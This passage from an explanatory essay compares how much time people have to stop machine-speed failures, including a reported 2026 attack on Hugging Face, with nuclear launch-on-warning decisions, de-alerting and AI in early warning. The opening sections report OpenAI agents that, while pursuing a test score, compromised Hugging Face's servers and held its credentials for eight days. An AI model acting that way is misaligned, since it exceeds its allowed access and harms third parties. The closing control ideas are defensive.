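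The division hardly matters for Slammer, because even a response within five minutes would have come too late. We can blame its spread on the owners who had ignored the patch, but not on the staff who responded within an hour.

Detection can take up much of an institution's reaction time, but the nuclear launch procedure doesn't show this, because satellites detect a missile within a minute and trained staff already know whom to call. Few organisations watch their software so closely, and an AI failure may look like ordinary activity until someone connects several signs. In most of the 2026 incidents, people took days or weeks to realise they had a decision to make, far longer than the decision itself would have taken.

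### Fast actions and slow failures

Hugging Face said the attack ran at machine speed, which is true of the individual actions. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* (skybrian, 2026) quotes the company's figure of about 17,600 recovered actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July. That is an average of one action every 22 seconds, whereas Knight's software made more than 30,000 trades in the same length of time.

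The average hides busy periods and leaves out any actions that investigators could not recover. Still, it shows why a failure made of fast actions can last for days. The agents had to explore unfamiliar systems, try something, read the result and share it with others before the next step, whereas a worm or Knight's program could repeat its actions without learning anything in between. Fortune (2026) reports that Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's analysis, thought the agent had been somewhat cautious while mapping out what it could do.

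The fastest part of the attack was the spread through Hugging Face's systems. According to Willison, the agents went from one compromised component to control of several groups of servers in under 13 hours, about 37 times as long as the American launch response. A company with staff on duty who took an alert seriously could have intervened many times in that period.

Agents may become faster. They lost time on the impossible tasks that OpenAI had accidentally given them, on failed attempts and on coordinating hundreds of copies, and better models could waste less of it. An attack that now takes 13 hours would have to become 37 times faster to finish within 21 minutes, which means halving its duration between five and six times. Nobody has published a series of comparable attacks from which to estimate how long that might take. An agent already familiar with a system could also do serious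 damage in one step.

Counting a failure's whole duration can also make it look easier to contain than it was, because it can do a lot of harm before anyone could reasonably be expected to act. People at Knight had 45 minutes to intervene, but the company lost about $10 million a minute on average. If they had stopped the failure after seven minutes, the company would still have lost roughly $70 million.

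### Harm without catastrophe

None of these failures was a catastrophe. Slammer disrupted cash machines, some flights and the data-entry terminals of one emergency call centre. The 2010 crash reversed within the hour, and the exchanges cancelled the trades made at the most absurd prices. Knight lost a very large sum and merged with a competitor the following year. The attack on Hugging Face exposed credentials and private code, but the company found no sign that the agents had tampered with its public models or data.

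These outcomes show that a machine can act faster than people can respond without causing a disaster. They are much weaker evidence that people could prevent one, because the limited damage often had little to do with the response. Slammer carried no instructions to delete or steal anything. If its author had added some, the worm would have carried them to tens of thousands of machines before anyone installed the first filter, and the filters could not have undone the damage. OpenAI's agents were trying to get a good score on a test. By the time OpenAI looked into their activity on 19 July, the agents had held Hugging Face's credentials for eight days, long enough to do far worse if they had been trying to.

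The list is also incomplete because it contains only failures that somebody noticed and made public. People may mistake very short ones for ordinary faults, and AI companies may still be unaware of others, as OpenAI was for weeks with the Medicare portal. The true range of speeds is therefore uncertain at both ends.

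## Whether the launch window is a physical limit or a choice

Nuclear planners could partly choose how much time they would have, unlike the staff who faced Slammer or the attack on Hugging Face. The American deadline exists only because the United States keeps launch on warning available, so a different policy could lengthen the window. Soviet planners faced the same flight times but chose differently, if Khromov's notes are right.

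### How launch on warning entered American plans

Declassified papers collected by the National Security Archive show that American officials argued about launch on warning for twenty years before they wrote it into the war plan. In June 1959 Jerome Wiesner, a scientist advising President Eisenhower, said that infrared sensors could provide enough warning to fire missiles before an attack destroyed them. Around the same time, analysts working for the National Security Council pointed out that missiles, unlike bombers, can't be recalled, and thought it essential never to launch them on a false warning.

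Robert McNamara, defense secretary under Kennedy and Johnson, seems to have seen the launch window both as a physical limit and as a choice. In 1961 he assured a senator that fifteen minutes of warning would be enough to assess an attack, consult the president and launch the alert bombers and some of the missiles. But a witness later recalled him furiously telling an Air Force general that the United States would never launch on warning while he was in office, even if it needed 10,000 Minuteman missiles to be sure enough survived. The story is second-hand, but it describes a real alternative, since a country whose weapons can survive an attack has less need to fire them quickly.

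New equipment made a quick launch easier. During the Cuban missile crisis, the secretary of the Air Force told Kennedy that a group of twenty Minuteman missiles, once on normal alert, could launch within thirty seconds. In 1968 planners at Strategic Air Command considered "fire on warning" the best military answer to a Soviet attempt to pin the missiles in their silos with explosions overhead, but "politically unacceptable". A White House analyst noted in 1969 that half the initial reports from one type of warning radar were false. He expected new satellites to give perhaps one false alarm a year.

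Those satellites came into service in the early 1970s, and Blair recalled practising launch on warning a hundred times as a missile officer between 1972 and 1974. Officials in Washington were still arguing against the practice. Paul Nitze, a veteran arms negotiator, said it would be "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis, although he thought vulnerable silos might force the country to adopt it.

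Launch time also depended on rules. Analysts at the aerospace company McDonnell Douglas estimated that crews needed 11 minutes to receive, check and carry out an order. Six minutes had once been enough, but the Air Force had lengthened the interval so that no crew would fire before all the others were ready. Blair said the estimate was out of date, and that in his time a launch took three minutes at most. If both figures were right for their own years, the Air Force cut launch time by at least eight minutes, more than a president has to deliberate, without anyone thinking faster.

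A 1978 Pentagon study found that the option might deter a Soviet attack. It also concluded that a president could decide to retaliate in a few minutes but "shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so". Defense Secretary Brown accepted the option as an interim measure while the silos remained vulnerable. The option entered the war plan on 1 October 1979 as an attack using only Minuteman missiles.

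Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, wanted Brown to remove it. He gave three reasons that autumn:

- The warning system was "just not good enough" to establish that the silos were under attack.
- Many of the American missiles would hit Soviet silos that were already empty.
- If the president ordered a larger attack a few minutes later, the explosions from the first would destroy many of the warheads arriving in the second.

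The memo probably went no further than Brzezinski. A few weeks later, the sensors helped officers reject the false alarm of November 1979, which counts against Odom's first objection. But they helped by detecting nothing, which is an easier test than confirming a real attack. Odom's other objections did not depend on the sensors.

A 1981 Pentagon report tested the option against missiles fired from submarines, with three and a half minutes between the first missile leaving the water and the first attacks on command posts. It found that no combination of systems and procedures could assess the warning, get a decision and send the order in that time. This is better evidence of an institutional limit than the president's seven minutes, because planners looked for a faster way and did not find one. However, the finding applies only to the equipment and procedures of 1981.

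The Reagan administration kept the option anyway. In a presidential directive, it ruled out relying on launch on warning "in an irrevocable manner", but it also wanted Soviet planners to face "strong uncertainty" about the American response. Later in the 1980s, planners added bombers and submarines to the option. As a candidate, George W. Bush criticised the high alert, and Barack Obama wanted to reduce the role of launch under attack, but neither changed the posture in office.

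### What the option adds

The case for keeping the option to launch under attack rests on vulnerable command posts as well as silos. A president who expects to lose contact with the forces may want to give an order while it can still reach them. A surprise attack also looks less attractive if the attacker believes the silos might be empty by the time its warheads arrive.

Opponents reply that submarines at sea would survive, so a president can wait and avoid starting a war over a false alarm.

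How much the option adds to deterrence depends on how many submarines would survive. Suppose a country has 400 warheads in silos and 720 on submarines at sea, and an attack destroys every missile still in its silo. The table shows the average number of warheads left for retaliation.

| | All submarines survive | One in ten survives |
|---|---|---|
| The president always rides out the attack | 720 | 72 |
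| One chance in four that the silo missiles leave in time | 820 | 172 |
| The silo missiles always leave in time | 1,120 | 472 |

If all the submarines survive, a one-in-four chance of a prompt launch raises the number of warheads an attacker can expect in retaliation by only 14%, and the 720 it would face anyway are enough to destroy any country. If nine in ten submarines are lost, the same chance more than doubles the expected retaliation. The argument for launch on warning is therefore much stronger for a country that doubts its submarines would survive.

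Silo missiles also increase the number of warheads an attacker needs, even if the missiles are never launched, so this benefit does not depend on the president deciding quickly. An attacker who aims two warheads at each silo, in case one fails, would use 800 to destroy 400 silos.

### The 2019 study

In its defense authorisation act for 2019, Congress asked for a study of how to give the president more time to decide about using nuclear weapons. The House of Representatives had wanted a narrower study of the benefits and risks of relying less on launch under attack, but agreed to the broader question after negotiations with the Senate.

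Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) wrote *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a federally funded research centre. They drew on a workshop, two table-top exercises and 33 interviews with current and former officials and other experts. They acknowledged that many of their conclusions were subjective.

They distinguished windows of a few minutes from windows of hours or days. A president would have only minutes if a massive attack threatened to destroy the silo missiles or the command system, which they considered the least likely reason for a quick nuclear decision. An enemy was more likely to use a nuclear weapon in a regional war, and the president might then have hours or a few days to respond. A president deciding whether to destroy an enemy's weapons before it could use them might have minutes or hours, and sometimes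 the deadline would be unclear.

Chambers and colleagues divided the decision into three phases: assessing the situation, developing and comparing possible responses, and directing the forces. A president might move back and forth between the first two and might never reach the third. This is closer to Boyd's full diagram of the loop than to a fixed sequence from warning to launch.

They identified four ways to relieve the time pressure.

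| Way to relieve pressure | Example |
|---|---|
| Make more time available | Detect an enemy's preparations before it launches |
| Use the available time better | Train senior advisers and prepare a crisis handbook |
| Reduce the need for a quick decision | Send more submarines to sea or develop mobile missiles |
| Remove the option of a quick decision | Give up prompt launch in some or all cases |

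Chambers and colleagues estimated that even perfect missile sensors would gain only seconds or minutes. On Blair's timeline the gain would be at most one minute, because a satellite already detects the launch within the first minute. Chambers and colleagues thought that preparing the president's advisers would be cheap and more useful. Most of these advisers had hardly practised the procedure, partly because cabinet members are busy.

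They advised against giving up prompt launch. In their view, the option complicates an enemy's plans, and modern safeguards make a launch on a false alarm extremely unlikely. They also worried that a president might run out of time and fail to order a strike that would have prevented further attacks.

Critics such as Blair and the Union of Concerned Scientists had already argued for ending the posture, and the study's own findings give them some support. The study describes American forces as highly survivable and a successful disarming attack as extremely unlikely, and it concludes that a massive missile launch would be the logical response in few circumstances. A critic can reasonably ask why a country should accept any risk of accidental war for an option its president should almost never use.

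Chambers and colleagues would answer that uncertainty about what the president will do deters an enemy. That is plausible, but submarines that would survive an attack already provide most of the deterrence. The claim about false alarms rests partly on past false alarms having ended safely, but there have been too few of them to rule out a serious risk.

### De-alerting and the race to re-alert

De-alerting means physically changing weapons so that nobody can launch them for a set time, usually hours or days. Technicians might store the warheads away from the missiles. A president could then take a warning seriously without having to choose between launching and losing the chance to launch.

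The main objection to lowering alert levels is that countries might race to ready their missiles in a crisis. Suppose two countries each need a day to do this, and one hears that the other has started. If it waits, the other may finish first and destroy its missiles before they can fire. So it starts too, and its preparations look like preparations for an attack. A country might even strike before its opponent had finished. The Pentagon's 2010 nuclear review rejected a lower alert rate for silo missiles for this reason. Chambers and colleagues agreed and added that crews who rarely expected to launch might lose their skills.

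The race would be most dangerous if the side that finished first could disarm the other, but submarines at sea make that much harder. The United States already accepts some of this risk, because its bombers are not on alert in peacetime and some of its submarines are in port. The study recommends practising how to make those bombers and submarines ready in a crisis.

Verification is also difficult because each side can trust that the other's missiles are still disabled only if re-alerting is easy to see, but seeing the other side re-alert may cause alarm. An agreement with Russia would reduce the risk, but Russia depends heavily on land-based missiles and has shown little interest.

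A government could also leave the missiles as they are and decide not to launch on warning. This would not create a race to re-alert, because the missiles would still be on alert. Chambers and colleagues objected that an enemy might learn of the decision, which would weaken deterrence. But if such a decision can remove the seven-minute deadline overnight, the deadline is hardly a physical limit.

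### Whether AI lengthens the window

Software might give the president more time. On Blair's timeline, the warning teams take three minutes to assess the satellite data. If an AI system did this instantly, the president could have ten minutes to deliberate instead of seven. But ground radars would still detect the missiles only between minutes 10 and 15, so the three extra minutes would come before the warning was confirmed. The president would still have two to seven minutes after confirmation.

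AI might help more by making the warning more reliable. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024. It uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile. Other programs could compare a heat signature with those of known missiles, or detect that a sensor has failed.

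The false-alarm calculation shows how much this could help. With one real attack a century and one false alert a year, an alert confirmed by a second sensor was genuine 49% of the time. If software removed 90% of false alerts from the first sensor and lost 1% of real ones, the second sensor would confirm about 94 real attacks and 10 false alerts over 10,000 years, so a confirmed alert would be genuine 90% of the time.

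The result changes if one program processes the data from both sensors and makes the same mistakes with both. If the second sensor then appeared to confirm 20% of the remaining false alerts, there would be 200 confirmed false alerts, and a confirmed alert would be genuine only 32% of the time, which is less reliable than the warning was without the software. Agahi reports that the Pentagon is examining AI that combines satellite, radar and other data, so the independence of the sensors is a practical concern.

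Detecting a launch is also easier than understanding it. A program may identify a missile correctly but fail to account for political reasons to think it is a test. Agahi cites the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, which killed more than 150 people, as an example of the danger of unverified AI assessments. However, the strike involved targeting rather than missile warning, and it is hard to separate the software's role from that of the underlying intelligence.

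More information can also take up the time it was supposed to save. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) argue that AI could overwhelm leaders with information in a crisis, even if people remain formally in charge. They imagine a system that correctly detects missile launchers moving, and a worried official who interprets the movement as a sign of preparations.

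Slovic and Lin support part of this argument with a survey experiment on nearly 3,000 American adults. Respondents read about a ground war with Iran that a nuclear strike on a city could end without further American military deaths. Support for the strike was 31.6% in the group told it would kill 100,000 civilians and 27.6% in the group told it would kill 2 million. When respondents later saw both options, support for the larger strike fell to 5.1%, but support for using one or the other rose to 40%. Slovic and Lin conclude that accurate information does not guarantee that people will give deaths their proper weight. The survey did not test AI or time pressure, but it suggests that extra minutes would do little to help a president with a badly designed menu of options.

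AI advice might be worse than no advice. Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three language models play 21 simulated war games against each other. At least one side chose a nuclear strike in 95% of the games, according to *A mesterséges intelligencia a legtöbb háborús konfliktust atombombával próbálná megoldani* (2026), a report on the Hungarian science site Qubit. The models might behave differently when advising a real commander, and Payne thinks it unlikely that anyone would let them decide on a launch.

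Opponents can use AI too, and a government that feared an AI-assisted attack on its command posts would want to respond sooner. New weapons add to the pressure, since American radars and satellites are badly placed to track low-flying cruise missiles and manoeuvring hypersonic ones. AI might also weaken the best reason for waiting, because better tracking could make countries doubt that their missiles and submarines would survive a first strike, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists warns. Those countries would move from the left-hand column of the earlier table towards the right, where launch on warning adds most.

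AI could lengthen the window by a few minutes, but faster attacks or less secure submarines could easily cancel the gain. Deciding to ride out the attack would give a president more time than any improvement in software.

### Promises to keep humans in control

Governments have mostly made promises about the last step of a launch decision. In its 2022 defence strategy, the United States committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for every decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A senior Trump administration official has since said that the administration also supports human control, according to Futurism.

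The 2024 statement is not a treaty and created no means of inspection. Asia Research Institute's *A nuclear war started by AI sounds like sci-fiction. It isn’t* proposes turning it into a pact that includes Russia. Until January 2025, however, Russia had refused to discuss reducing nuclear risks unless the talks also covered the war in Ukraine.

These promises would still let a president make the final choice alone after AI had identified the threat, estimated the damage and ranked the options. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, questions whether human control means much if events move so fast that leaders must rely on AI to keep up. It calls for regular independent reviews of how AI affects nuclear systems.

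According to *Как фалшивите видеоклипове могат да доведат до края на света?* on the Bulgarian site Dnes.bg, Erin Dumbacher argued in *Foreign Affairs* for extending the promise to early warning. She wants people to control those systems at least until engineers can prevent AI from inventing facts. Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists, quoted in Futurism, could find no standing Pentagon guidance on whether or how to use AI in nuclear command.

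### Gaining time in an AI failure

The same choices exist for AI failures, and some are easier to make. A company can limit how fast its AI agents act, which gives its operators more time to stop a spreading failure, whereas nobody can slow an enemy's missile.

A company can also delay when dangerous permissions take effect, much as de-alerting delays a launch. Suppose an AI agent needs five new permissions, one after another, to reach a company's most sensitive servers, and each takes four hours to take effect. A runaway agent would need at least 20 hours, unless it found a way around the controls. Competition could undermine these delays, as a crisis could undermine de-alerting, because a company that feared falling behind would be tempted to shorten them.

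Backups give a company time to respond, roughly as submarines do for a nuclear power. If an agent starts deleting records and staff have a complete copy from the night before on a machine the agent cannot reach, they will lose at most a day's work, so they can take an hour to find out what went wrong. Backups do not help if the agent publishes private data, because nobody can make the data secret again. In that case, the company has to slow the agent down or stop it sooner.
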